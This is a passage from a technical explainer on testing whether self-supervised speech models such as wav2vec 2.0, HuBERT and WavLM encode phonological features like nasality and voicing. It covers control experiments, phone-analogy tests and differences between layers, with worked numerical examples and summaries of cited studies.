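Comparing each patient with healthy speakers from the same collection is better, but each feature needs its own comparison. In COPAS, the average d′ for nasality was 3.33, close to the overall average of about 3.0, while the d′ for vowel lowness was more than twice as high as elsewhere. Dividing every score by one correction factor for the collection would make the Dutch vowels look too clear or the consonants too unclear. A COPAS speaker with a lowness d′ of 3.05 would be average among healthy speakers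 overall, but would have 39% of the separation that healthy speakers show on the same test.

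## Checking that the model learned the contrast

A high d′ on new tokens shows that a model's activations separate two sets of phones, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the feature. The sets may already be separable in the recording, or almost any two sets of phones may separate equally well. The direction may be specific to particular phones or voices, or it may track another feature that often occurs with the one it is named after. Each of these explanations has a control, a version of the experiment that isolates or removes it.

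### Spectral baselines and untrained networks

A stop has a silence and a burst where a nasal has a low murmur, so even a plain spectrum separates the two to some degree. A spectral baseline repeats the whole test, from phone vectors to d′, on mel spectrograms or MFCCs. If the baseline's d′ on new tokens is as high as the model's, the model still encodes the contrast, but the experiment gives no evidence that it learned the contrast in training.

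A spectral baseline's scores can depend heavily on how the researcher extracts the phone vectors, as they did for MFCCs on phone analogies. For a fair comparison, the baseline should use the extraction method that works best for it. A baseline that joins several neighbouring frames is also worth trying, since a transformer frame can draw on much more of the recording than a single spectral frame.

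An untrained network is a closer match because it has the same layers and number of coordinates as the model, but its weights are random. Random weights mix the input without erasing it, so sounds that differ in the recording usually still differ in the output.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, showed how much a control with random weights can matter, and noted that earlier studies of phonemes in speech networks had left it out. They tested a transformer and a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) built to transcribe speech, and a second recurrent network that matched spoken captions to images. They used a linear classifier to predict the phoneme from the activations at a single time step. Training made a clear difference to the scores in the transformer, but in the recurrent networks the scores with trained and random weights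 were close.

Chrupała and colleagues' explanation is that each layer of a random recurrent network recombines its inputs and mixes in the preceding time steps, which can make phonemes easier for a linear classifier to find. In a random transformer, the first layer already mixes every frame with all the others, and extra layers don't help. When they averaged the activations over whole utterances, training made a large difference in the recurrent networks too. From the single-step classifier alone, they would have concluded that these networks learned little about phonemes. All three networks were trained with transcripts or images, so the scores don't carry over to wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, but the recommendation to test a random network does.

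Tanibata and colleagues' early checkpoints approximate an untrained baseline for self-supervised models. After 100 training steps, HuBERT's F1 scores for individual phonemes, averaged within classes such as nasals and stops, were between 0.13 and 0.25. By the end of training, they had reached 0.82 for nasals and 0.71 for stops, so HuBERT learned most of this ability during training. But picking out [m] among 38 phonemes is much harder than telling nasals from stops, and a nearly untrained network might already do the easier task well.

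A trained network can score much higher than an untrained one even if training only rescaled the coordinates. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the averages differed by (2, 1), the standard deviations were 2 and 0.5, and d′ along the difference of means was 1.24. If training only halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, the difference becomes (1, 2), both standard deviations become 1, and d′ rises to 2.24, although the vectors contain the same information. Fisher's direction gives 2.24 before and after, because it already corrects for the spread. Computing d′ along both directions for both networks shows whether training added information or only made it easier to extract with the difference of means.

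### A network trained on other sounds

Testing whether a model needed speech to learn the contrast requires comparing it with a model trained on non-speech audio. An untrained network isn't enough, since training on any audio might teach a model to detect bursts and hums. Tanibata and colleagues list the lack of this comparison among their limitations. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026), de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues trained six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models on 831 hours of Dutch and compared them with a wav2vec 2.0 model that other researchers had trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound.

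They scored phones with linear discriminant analysis, a multi-class relative of Fisher's method, by measuring how tightly the tokens of each phone clustered in held-out data. The models trained on speech did better than those trained on other sounds. In the one wav2vec 2.0 model whose training they plotted, this advantage appeared at around 10,000 steps for most kinds of linguistic structure, including phones. Before that, the model had learned little about phones that it couldn't have learned from other sounds.

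All the test recordings came from one man reading audiobooks, so differences between voices can't explain the result, but it may not hold for other speakers. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also scored phone categories rather than features. The non-speech model and its checkpoints are public, so repeating the test for nasality doesn't require training a new network.

### All 84 ways to split nine phones

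For nasality, Muller and colleagues compare three nasals with six stops. There are 84 ways to choose three phones out of nine, so a researcher can compute a direction for every split, score each on new tokens and see where the nasal-stop split ranks.

This control is needed because a model can separate nasals from stops without representing nasality. Suppose a model tells nine phones apart but represents nothing that any of them share. Each phone's average is six standard deviations from every other, and the tokens scatter equally in all directions. Every split of three phones against six then has a d′ of 3. The averages of the two sets are closer together than those of single phones, but within each set, all the phone averages fall at the same point on the line between the set averages, so differences between phones add no spread along it.

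Now suppose a second model also moves the three nasals four standard deviations along a direction of their own. The scores become:

| Nasals in the set of three | Number of splits | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the real split) | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 20 | 2.7 |

The real split now scores highest by a wide margin. In wrong splits with one nasal in the set of three, nasals make up a third of both sets, so nasality cancels out. The other wrong splits score a little lower because they divide nasals and stops unevenly, which increases the spread within each set more than the separation between the sets.

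If the phones were interchangeable, the real split would be equally likely to take any of the 84 ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/84, or about 0.012, however many recordings there are. That passes the usual 5% threshold for a single test. But Muller and colleagues use nine contrasts, and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0056. A test of nasality with nine phones can't meet that threshold, no matter how well the model encodes nasality.

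Using only the voiced stops [b], [d] and [ɡ] makes the problem worse. There are 20 ways to split six phones into two sets of three, but swapping the sets only reverses the direction and leaves d′ unchanged, so only 10 splits are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.1, and the split that best isolates nasality can't produce a significant result. Adding phones, for example from other languages, solves this. Five nasals and eight stops allow 1,287 splits.

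Some of the 84 splits are also real contrasts. Separating [p], [t] and [k] from the rest gives the voicing contrast. Three other splits separate the sounds made with the lips ([p], [b] and [m]), the tongue tip or the back of the tongue from the rest. If voicing scored higher than nasality, the p-value for nasality would rise to 0.024, but this would not be a reason to doubt that the model encodes nasality, whereas a rank in the middle of the 84 would be.

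### Control tasks and selectivity

Splitting phones at random is the speech equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns random tags to words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The equivalent for d′ is the real split's score minus the average score of the other splits. In the example, this difference is 5.0 − 2.85, or about 2.2, for the model with nasality and zero for the model without it.

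Selectivity can reveal a difference that an untrained baseline misses. Hewitt and Liang also ran their linear probe on an untrained network, which received the same word vectors as the text model ELMo:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

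ELMo's second layer beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real tags. But the probe was much worse at memorising random tags from that layer than from the untrained network, so it probably relied less on recognising individual words. The 0.3-point gain may therefore understate how much the layer had learned about parts of speech.

For speech, all tokens of a phone have to share the same random label. *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings* (English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen, 2023) trained 39 probes for voicing, nasality and frication on TIMIT, using a wav2vec 2.0 model already adapted to transcribe speech. As a control, it replaced the training labels with random values and trained new probes, which stayed close to chance. This shows that a probe with 200 hidden units can't memorise random labels for 175,232 tokens. It doesn't rule out that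 the original probes memorised the label for each phone, because two tokens of [m] could get different random labels in the control, so recognising [m] didn't help to predict them.

One objection to control tasks mostly doesn't apply to phones, but another does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that each word has a fixed random tag, whereas a real word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb, so the control rewards pure memorisation in a way that real language doesn't. Phones mostly avoid this problem, since [m] is nasal in every context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its own probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, although other experiments in the study suggested that the method was selective. This objection holds for phones, since a random split can score well because the model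 represents each phone distinctly. The split's d′ therefore mostly measures how distinct the phones are in the model, which is still the right amount to subtract when testing whether nasals share anything.

A stricter control shuffles the labels only among examples that share a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so the shuffled labels keep only their relation to position. On average, probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by 0.284 and 0.263 in area under the ROC curve for the two models. In speech, one could shuffle the nasal and oral labels among tokens that follow the same sound. Any separation that survives the shuffle comes from the preceding sounds. Choi and colleagues found that the features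 of these sounds are also present in each frame.

Random directions can serve as a baseline too. Muller and colleagues studied 3,374 speakers and reported that speakers with the same disease have similar profiles of five consonant d′ scores in different languages, with average cosines above 0.95. But according to *CANDOR* (2026), which describes a collection of dysarthric speech, random directions also give cosines of about 0.93, and a prespecified test of whether each disease has its own stable profile was inconclusive. Cosines tend to be high when every score is positive. For example, the profiles (4, 2, 3, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 3, 2, 4) rank the contrasts in opposite orders, yet their cosine is 0.84. Subtracting each profile's average first gives a cosine of −1, which better reflects the opposite orders.

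### Holding out whole phones

Leaving out whole phones tests directly for a shared feature. For voicing, a researcher can estimate the direction from two pairs,

$$w\propto(\bar h_{b}-\bar h_{p})+(\bar h_{d}-\bar h_{t}),$$

and then measure d′ between [ɡ] and [k]. In the model whose phones share nothing, the difference between [ɡ] and [k] is at right angles to both differences in the formula, so the expected d′ is zero. New tokens of [b] and [p] would still have scored well.

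A shared voicing feature won't give the full score either. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the directions from single pairs had a cosine of about 0.5 with the direction from all the data. If that direction is the shared part and the rest of each pair's difference is unrelated to the others, a d′ of 6 for [ɡ] and [k] along their own direction would fall to about 1.9 along the direction from the other two pairs. A drop of that size is compatible with a shared feature, but a score near zero is not. Leaving out each pair in turn guards against a single lucky or unlucky result.

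For nasality, one could compute the direction from [m] versus [b] and [n] versus [d], then test it on the held-out pair [ŋ] and [ɡ] in matched words such as *rang* and *rag*.

A spectrogram can also pass this test, because voicing adds low-frequency energy to all three of [b], [d] and [ɡ]. Success on new phones therefore shows that the contrast is general, but not that the model learned it. The spectral baseline and the untrained network need the same held-out test, and comparing their scores with the trained model's shows what training contributed.

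### Separating speech sounds from voices

A direction can also pick up differences between speakers. If women produce 60% of the nasal tokens and 40% of the stop tokens, the direction contains 0.2 times the average difference between women's and men's voices. This hardly matters in TIMIT, because every speaker reads sentences with both kinds of sound. In a collection such as VoxAngeles, some phones come only from speakers of a few languages, so the imbalance can be large.

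How much damage this does depends on how the model stores voices. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined three models that predict upcoming speech from past speech. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones, then found the main directions along which each set of averages varied. For the top 20 speaker directions in the largest model, the absolute cosine with the closest phone direction averaged only 0.13 and was at most 0.26.

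They then removed the speaker directions from every frame. For a frame $z$ and a speaker direction $v$ of length one, the new frame is

$$z'=z-(z\cdot v)\,v.$$

Doing this for all 40 directions raised a linear classifier's error in identifying speakers from 0.45% to 82.3%, but barely changed its error on phones, from 25.2% to 25.4%. Directions from 251 other speakers also worked on new voices. Removing 57 of these directions raised the speaker error to 65.5% and reduced errors in matching sound sequences across speakers from 4.11% to 3.80%.

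An average cosine of 0.13 isn't remarkable by itself, since the best of 39 random matches in a 512-dimensional space would be around 0.11. The finding is more convincing when compared with an untrained network. Mohamed and colleagues found that the two main speaker directions line up closely with the two main phone directions in an untrained version of the same model, and that training reduced this alignment.

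Mohamed and colleagues extended the comparison to HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. They measured how much of the variation among phone averages remains as speaker directions are removed one by one. All the trained models scored high. Untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, though lower than the trained models, so the architecture may account for part of the separation between phone and speaker information there. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) found the same broad pattern in wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese (*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*).

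Gubian and colleagues also tested lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words. In the models, phones and tones overlapped least in Mandarin, more in Vietnamese and most in Thai. The strength of the dependence between phones and tones in the test recordings followed the same order. This fits the idea that models separate properties that vary independently in speech. Nasality and sonorance don't vary independently, and their directions may overlap for the same reason.

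Near-orthogonal subspaces make a voice difference less likely to distort a nasality direction, but they describe averages, so the direction still needs testing on new speakers. Mohamed and colleagues found little difference between testing phone classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar speakers, although all the speakers were reading English audiobooks. For unbalanced collections, a simple precaution is to subtract each speaker's average activation before computing the direction. In Liu and colleagues' largest model, this raised the speaker error to 76% and left the phone error unchanged at 25.2%.

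### Predicting activations from features

A correlated feature is harder to rule out because it can pass every test described so far. Suppose a model encodes voicing but not nasality. Because half of the six stops are voiceless, the difference in voicing between nasals and stops can alone produce a nasality d′ of up to 1.2 when each phone has the same number of tokens. The severely dysarthric speaker's score of 1.1 is within that range.

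Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with correlated features by reversing the probe. An ordinary probe predicts a feature from the activations. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from many features at once, using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The score is the share of the variation in held-out activations that the prediction misses:

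$$\mathrm{UV}=\frac{SS_{\text{residual}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}=1-R^2.$$

They then remove one group of features, fit the regression again and record how much this unexplained variance rises. The rise measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

In the example where the activations encode voicing but not nasality, suppose voicing accounts for half of their variance and noise for the other half. With both labels in the regression, the unexplained fraction of the variance is 0.5. Removing the nasality label leaves it at 0.5, but removing the voicing label raises it to 0.875, because nasality explains only a quarter of the variance in voicing. The regression therefore correctly attributes the separation to voicing.

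Shen and colleagues applied the method to about 230,000 frames of English audiobooks. Their features included 25 acoustic measurements, the estimated probability of each phone, and the speaker's identity. With ordinary probes on wav2vec 2.0, they identified speakers with up to 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average over classes) and phones with up to 70.3%. But speaker identity accounted for little of the variation in the activations, and removing it from the encoding probe had less effect than removing either the phone probabilities or the acoustic measurements.

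The difference was clearer in a version of wav2vec 2.0 that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recover phones from its top layers with above-chance accuracy. But from about layer 7 upwards, removing the phone probabilities hardly changed the unexplained variance, and in the top layers speaker identity accounted for almost all the variance. So d′ can show that a contrast is readable, but not that it has much influence on the activations.

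Removing features also leaves the regression with fewer inputs, which could by itself raise the unexplained variance. Shen and colleagues checked this by shuffling a group's values instead of deleting them, and got nearly the same results. Group size does affect comparisons between groups, however. Cutting the word features from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original value, so comparing the same features across models is safer than ranking different features within one model.

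Shen and colleagues did not test individual phonological features, but the method would suit such tests. For nasality, the phones would have to include sounds such as [l] and [w], which are sonorant but not nasal.

Another approach is to remove the competing feature from the activations before probing. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) used regression to subtract phoneme information, then probed for words. Accuracy fell substantially in most layers, but the results were mixed in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0, which suggests that those layers encode words partly independently of their phonemes. The subtraction left some phoneme information behind, so a researcher who subtracts voicing before measuring nasality should check that the voicing d′ has fallen to about zero.

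### Which result counts against the claim

In the table, "baseline" scores are for new tokens, with phone vectors extracted in the way that suits the baseline best.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result against a learned, shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| The sound already separates the sets | Spectral baseline | Baseline d′ is as high as the model's |
| The architecture separates them | Untrained network of the same shape | Baseline d′ is as high as the model's |
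| Any audio would teach the contrast | Network trained on non-speech sound | Baseline d′ is as high as the model's |
| Any split of the phones would separate | Every other split of the same phones | The real split ranks in the middle |
| The direction fits particular phones | Whole phones held out | d′ is near zero on the new phones |
| The direction fits particular voices | Whole speakers held out | d′ is near zero for new speakers |
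| Neighbouring sounds differ | Tokens matched by context | d′ is near zero within matched contexts |
| A correlated feature separates the sets | Encoding probe, or phones matched on that feature | Removing the feature's label leaves the unexplained variance the same, or d′ is near zero for the matched phones |

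## Testing the directions on new phones, languages and layers

Holding out whole phones tests one direction at a time. In *[b] = [d]*, Choi and colleagues ran hundreds of similar tests using phone analogies, such as predicting [b] from [d] − [t] + [p].

### Building and scoring an analogy

An analogy needs four phones whose PanPhon features $h$ satisfy

$$h_{p_1}-h_{p_2}=h_{p_3}-h_{p_4}.$$

[b] and [p] differ only in voicing, as do [d] and [t], so these four phones qualify. [b] also differs from [d] in the same place features as [p] does from [t]. Both comparisons lead to the same prediction,

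$$r_{[b]}\approx r_{[d]}-r_{[t]}+r_{[p]},$$

so each analogy tests two contrasts at once, here voicing and place. A contrast can involve several features. [m] and [b] form a valid analogy with [n] and [d], for example, although each pair differs in both nasality and sonorance.

PanPhon marks a feature as 0 when it doesn't apply to a phone, which complicates the subtraction. If +, 0 and − were coded as 1, 0 and −1, a step from 0 to + would equal a step from − to 0. Choi and colleagues avoid this by giving each feature two numbers: (1, 0) for +, (0, 1) for − and (0, 0) for 0.

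TIMIT's test portion yields 236 of these quadruplets from 43 phones, and VoxAngeles yields 468 from 57. Each set of four phones counts four times, because any of the four can be the target, so the 236 English quadruplets come from only 59 sets. Many of these sets share phones, so one poorly represented phone can cause many failures.

To score an analogy, they draw random tokens of the four phones, calculate the cosine between the real [b] and the predicted one, and average over 1,000 draws. They compare this average with two baselines. The same-phone baseline is the average cosine between two different tokens of [b], and the different-phone baseline is the average cosine between a [b] and a random phone other than [b]. The analogy succeeds if

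$$\overline{\cos}([b],\text{other phone})<\overline{\cos}([b],[d]-[t]+[p])<\overline{\cos}([b],\text{another }[b]).$$

They repeat the sampling ten times and require that the 99% confidence intervals don't overlap. The success rate is the share of quadruplets that pass.

Even a perfect analogy should score below the same-phone baseline. The predicted vector combines three tokens and contains the random variation of all three, whereas the vector for a real [b] contains the variation of only one token.

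### Success rates in English and 95 other languages

The table gives the success rate for the best layer of each model.

| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC, frames averaged | 19% | 19% |
| MFCC, audio cut first | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram, frames averaged | 0% | 0% |

HuBERT and WavLM score far above every spectral baseline on TIMIT. For wav2vec 2.0, the comparison depends on how the baseline's phone vectors are made. When the researchers cut out each phone's audio first, which may help by evening out loudness, MFCCs beat wav2vec 2.0 on both collections and HuBERT on VoxAngeles. The neural models also have a small advantage in the table because each one's score is the best from 25 layers.

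Many of the phones in VoxAngeles also occur in English, the language that the three models learned from. Of the 468 analogies, 316 include at least one phone that is not in TIMIT. WavLM passed about 435 analogies. Even if it passed all 152 that use only TIMIT phones, it must have passed at least about 280 of the other 316, which is good evidence that its success extends to new phones. HuBERT passed only about 210 analogies, so it may have passed as few as about 60 of the 316.

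HuBERT's drop from 94% to 45% may be due more to the old field recordings than to new phones. HuBERT was trained on audiobooks, while WavLM's training data was noisier and more varied, which may have prepared it better for such recordings. Scoring the 152 analogies with familiar phones separately would help to find the cause, because if HuBERT also does badly on those, new phones can't be the main problem.

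*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* made this kind of split for WavLM. It computed feature directions from English speech and used them to identify the phones in VoxAngeles, given hand-marked boundaries. The error measure penalizes a wrong phone less if it shares most features with the right one. The error was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and about 50% higher, at 9.4, for phones that don't, but the English directions still worked well for these new phones.

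Clicks are a more extreme case, because English doesn't use them as consonants. Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, studied G|ui and West !Xoon, two languages of southern Africa with 52 and 43 click consonants. They fine-tuned seven wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models on about five hours of transcribed G|ui and, separately, on 1.4 hours of West !Xoon. The models consistently made fewer errors on clicks than on other sounds. HuBERT models pre-trained only on English did better than wav2vec 2.0 models pre-trained on 53 to more than 1,400 languages.

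This shows that English pre-training is a good starting point for learning clicks, but not that a frozen English model already has directions for them. When Taguchi and colleagues froze the main weights of one multilingual model and trained only small added layers, its error rate on G|ui nearly doubled. Clicks are also unusually easy for people to identify, so any model may learn them easily from some labelled examples.

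### How easily an analogy can succeed

The lower baseline is easy to beat because two of the phones in the sum already resemble the target. [p] has the same place of articulation as the target [b], [d] has the same voicing, and all of them are stops. A random phone is usually something quite different, such as a vowel or a fricative.

A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose each phone's average vector has a squared length of 1, divided among orthogonal parts:

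- 0.4 that all phones share
- 0.3 that all stops share
- 0.25 for place, with opposite signs for lips and tongue tip
- 0.05 for voicing, with opposite signs for voiced and voiceless

Each token adds random variation with a squared length of 0.5, and a random other phone has only the first part in common with [b]. The cosines are then:

| Compared with a token of [b] | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Another token of [b] | 0.67 |
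| [p] alone | 0.60 |
| [d] − [t] + [p] | 0.52 |
| [t] − [d] + [p], with the voicing step reversed | 0.38 |
| [d] − [t] + [p], if the stops share no voicing or place directions | 0.32 |
| A random other phone | 0.27 |

All four rows between the baselines would count as successes. For the second-to-last prediction, I replaced the voicing and place parts with a part unique to each phone, so the model has no feature directions that could make the analogy work. The prediction still passes because a stop is more like [b] than a random phone is.

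Researchers had already found this weakness in word analogies, which the phone test is modelled on. For example, the vector *king* − *man* + *woman* is near *queen*. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that the standard scoring hides how small the offset (*woman* − *man*) often is, because it excludes the three input words from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word to the sum was the starting word (here *king*) in 93% of cases.

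Linzen also tried skipping the step and answering with the starting word's nearest neighbour. This got 70% of plurals right, since *bananas* is already close to *banana*. Even stepping in the opposite direction got 45% right. But across all types of analogy, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour alone about 24%, so the step did help. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, likewise reports that the method works less well when the words are less similar.

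Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the analogy score into parts. For average phone vectors $b$, $p$, $d$ and $t$, with the steps $o=d-t$ and $o'=b-p$, the split is

$$b\cdot(p+o)=b\cdot p+o\cdot o'+o\cdot p.$$

Only the middle term measures whether the two voicing steps agree. In the small model with shared features, the three terms are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1, so most of the score comes from the similarity between [p] and [b]. Fournier and colleagues found the same imbalance in word vectors.

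The phone test is more lenient than the word test in that a phone analogy only has to come closer to its target than a random phone does on average, whereas a word analogy has to find the right word among thousands.

The phone test can also fail a correct analogy. If all phones in the small model shared 0.9 of their squared length instead of 0.4, a random phone would have a cosine of 0.60 with [b]. The correct sum would still have 0.52 and would fail, because it contains the variation of three tokens. With a token variation of $N$ and a shared part of $S$, a perfect analogy passes only if

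$$S<\sqrt{\frac{1+N}{1+3N}}.$$

Mel spectrograms may score 0% partly for this reason, since spectra of different sounds have much in common and vary with loudness. Cutting the audio first would reduce that variation, which fits the large gain for MFCCs. The success rate therefore depends on both how noisy the tokens are and how regularly the model arranges its phones.

Three changes would make the test more informative. Averaging each phone's tokens first would remove most of the noise, and subtracting the average of all phones would remove what the phones have in common. The prediction should then count as a success only if it is closer to [b] than either [p] or [d] is.

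### Comparing the steps themselves

Choi and colleagues ran a second test that avoids several of these problems. It uses the pairing consistency score of Fournier and colleagues, which compares the steps between phones instead of their endpoints. For voicing, the steps might be [b] − [p], [d] − [t] and [ɡ] − [k]. The test calculates the cosine between each pair of steps, then shuffles the second phones to get mismatched steps such as [b] − [t], [d] − [k] and [ɡ] − [p]. The score is the probability that two correct steps have a higher cosine than two mismatched steps, so 0.5 is chance.

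In the version of the small model without shared voicing or place, correct and mismatched steps are all orthogonal. The score is therefore 0.5, even though this version passed the analogy test.

The comparison with shuffled pairs matters because steps can be parallel even when the pairs are mismatched. If countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues found positive average cosines for such shuffled pairs in word2vec word vectors. For the correct pairs, the consistency score averaged 0.85 for grammatical endings such as plurals, but only 0.56 for factual relations such as capitals.

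This score can also be misleading when there are few pairs. Suppose stops share place directions but have no common voicing direction. The three correct voicing steps are then orthogonal, so their cosines are 0. The mismatched steps include differences in place, and each place appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their cosines are negative. The correct steps therefore have the higher cosine in every comparison, and the score is 1. Also reporting the average cosine between correct steps, which is 0 here, would reveal the problem.

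On this second test, the speech models again did better than the spectral baselines. They scored above chance on unfamiliar phones, though lower than on familiar ones. Because the test uses averaged phone vectors, noisy tokens can't explain the models' advantage as easily. The test is therefore better evidence for shared directions than the success rates are, but it covers fewer phones. Only 36 of the 236 quadruplets in TIMIT and 112 of the 468 in VoxAngeles were usable.

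### Which layer to use

The best layer depended on the test. Success rates peaked in the last layer for HuBERT and WavLM and in a middle layer for wav2vec 2.0. With only the centre frame of each phone, the best layers were again the last (24th) for HuBERT and WavLM and the 9th for wav2vec 2.0, as Choi and colleagues found in their work on phonetic context. Pairing consistency varied much less between layers and usually peaked in the middle, even for HuBERT and WavLM.

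Choi and colleagues don't explain this disagreement, but token noise is one possible reason. The success rate uses individual tokens, so it should rise in layers where tokens of the same phone are more alike. Pairing consistency uses averages, so it doesn't reflect that improvement. Tokens of the same phone could therefore be more alike in the last layer of WavLM without the directions being more regular.

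Steadier tokens help in practice because they raise d′. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* compared the layers of four large models by how well feature directions located phone boundaries, and WavLM's last layer was best on both TIMIT and VoxAngeles. XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, wasn't reliably better than the English version.

Vowel and consonant analogies also differed in how well they worked across WavLM's layers. Both kinds did best in the last layer, but vowel analogies had an earlier peak in the first ten layers. Consonant analogies had an earlier peak between layers 10 and 20 in VoxAngeles, and peaks in both ranges in TIMIT. Choi and colleagues suggest that vowels need less context. A vowel's resonances are mostly audible during the vowel itself, while the evidence for a consonant such as [pʰ] extends into the sounds around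 it. The layer pattern hardly changed with the feature or the number of features that differed. This fits an explanation based on timing, but no experiment has varied the timing directly.

### When every cosine approaches 1

Choi and colleagues attribute the lower success rates in wav2vec 2.0's later layers to the model's cosine similarities collapsing towards 1, which doesn't happen in WavLM.

A few very large coordinates can produce this effect. The vectors (100, 10) and (100, −10) have opposite second coordinates, but their cosine is 0.98 because the first coordinate is much larger. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) reports such coordinates in XLSR-53, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 53 languages. In layer 22, one coordinate averaged 27,151 over a sample of Spanish speech and the next largest averaged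 7,948, while the median was about −459.

A milder version of the problem is common. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports an average cosine of at least 0.2 between random pairs of vectors in every layer of the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper models it tested.

The information can remain even when cosines are high. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues used cosines between frames to search 1,000 Spanish sentences for spoken words. With the best layer, 55% of the top ten results contained the right word, compared with 17% for MFCCs. The search also worked in the last layers, where the cosines hardly varied, so the small remaining differences were useful.

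A feature direction is a difference of means, so a constant offset cancels out. A large coordinate that varies from token to token is more harmful, because chance differences in it can dominate the direction. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the direction prevents this.

### Why wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ

The collapse only partly explains why wav2vec 2.0 does worse in its later layers. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) investigated why phoneme information falls in the final layers of wav2vec 2.0 but not in those of HuBERT. They measured this information with canonical correlation, which constant offsets and large coordinates don't distort in this way.

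HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in their loss and in the source of their training targets. Only HuBERT trains in rounds, starting from scratch each time with labels from the previous model. To separate the effects of these two differences, Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT for two rounds with its usual loss and, separately, for two rounds with the wav2vec 2.0 loss.

With either loss, phoneme information fell sharply beyond layer 9 after one round of training but stayed high after two. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds combined resembled the first-round models, so longer training didn't cause the difference. A third round of HuBERT training preserved phoneme information about as well as the second and further reduced speaker information.

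Their explanation is that the last layers convert what the model has learned into the form the training targets require. First-round targets are clusters of MFCCs, which don't match phonemes closely, so the last layers move back towards acoustic detail. Second-round targets come from a middle layer of the first model, where phoneme information is already strong, so keeping that information in the last layers helps the model predict the targets.

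This result fits the success rates for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and probably for WavLM, which has the same training task as HuBERT. However, Huo and Dunbar tested only BASE models and measured phoneme identity, whereas the analogy tests used LARGE models. Their result can't explain the gap between HuBERT and WavLM on VoxAngeles. Differences in training data and added noise are more likely causes.

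### When phone structure appears during training

De Heer Kloots and colleagues repeated this comparison in their Dutch experiment and followed it through training. They used six models, two each of wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT, with different random starting weights. They calculated the clustering scores from 50 tokens of each of 37 phones.

In the wav2vec 2.0 model plotted in detail, the match between activations and MFCCs rose steeply and levelled off within the first 10,000 training steps. Phone clustering also improved from the start, overtaking the non-speech model at about the same point. The differences between layers emerged between 10,000 and 50,000 steps and then changed little. Phone scores levelled off before 100,000 steps, and another 100,000 steps improved them very little.

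The order was similar in first-round HuBERT, with acoustics first, then phones, syllables and words, and grammar last. In second-round HuBERT, the different kinds of structure developed more in parallel, and phones and syllables peaked first. The first-round model had also represented phones and syllables best in the layer that supplied the new labels. Second-round HuBERT kept its phone clusters in the final layers, while the other two model types lost much of theirs. Models with different starting weights gave the same pattern.

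However, clusters can form without shared feature directions. Running the pairing consistency test on saved checkpoints would show whether the directions appear at the same time as the clusters or later.

### Fine-tuning for phone recognition

Training with phone labels makes analogies more successful. Choi and colleagues compared XLSR-53 with two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to transcribe phones. On TIMIT, both versions had higher success rates than the original in nearly every layer.

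Success rose sharply in Wav2Vec2Phoneme's deeper layers, while MultIPA improved mostly in its earlier ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that Wav2Vec2Phoneme had to learn more general features because its labelled data covered many more languages than MultIPA's seven. It also had more data overall, so the number of languages may not be the reason. Fine-tuning both models on equal amounts of speech, from few languages and from many, would separate the effect of the number of languages from that of the amount of data.

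A fine-tuned model may be the better tool for recognising phones or scoring speakers, though its directions no longer come from unlabelled speech alone.

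## Moving activations along a direction and recognising phones with it

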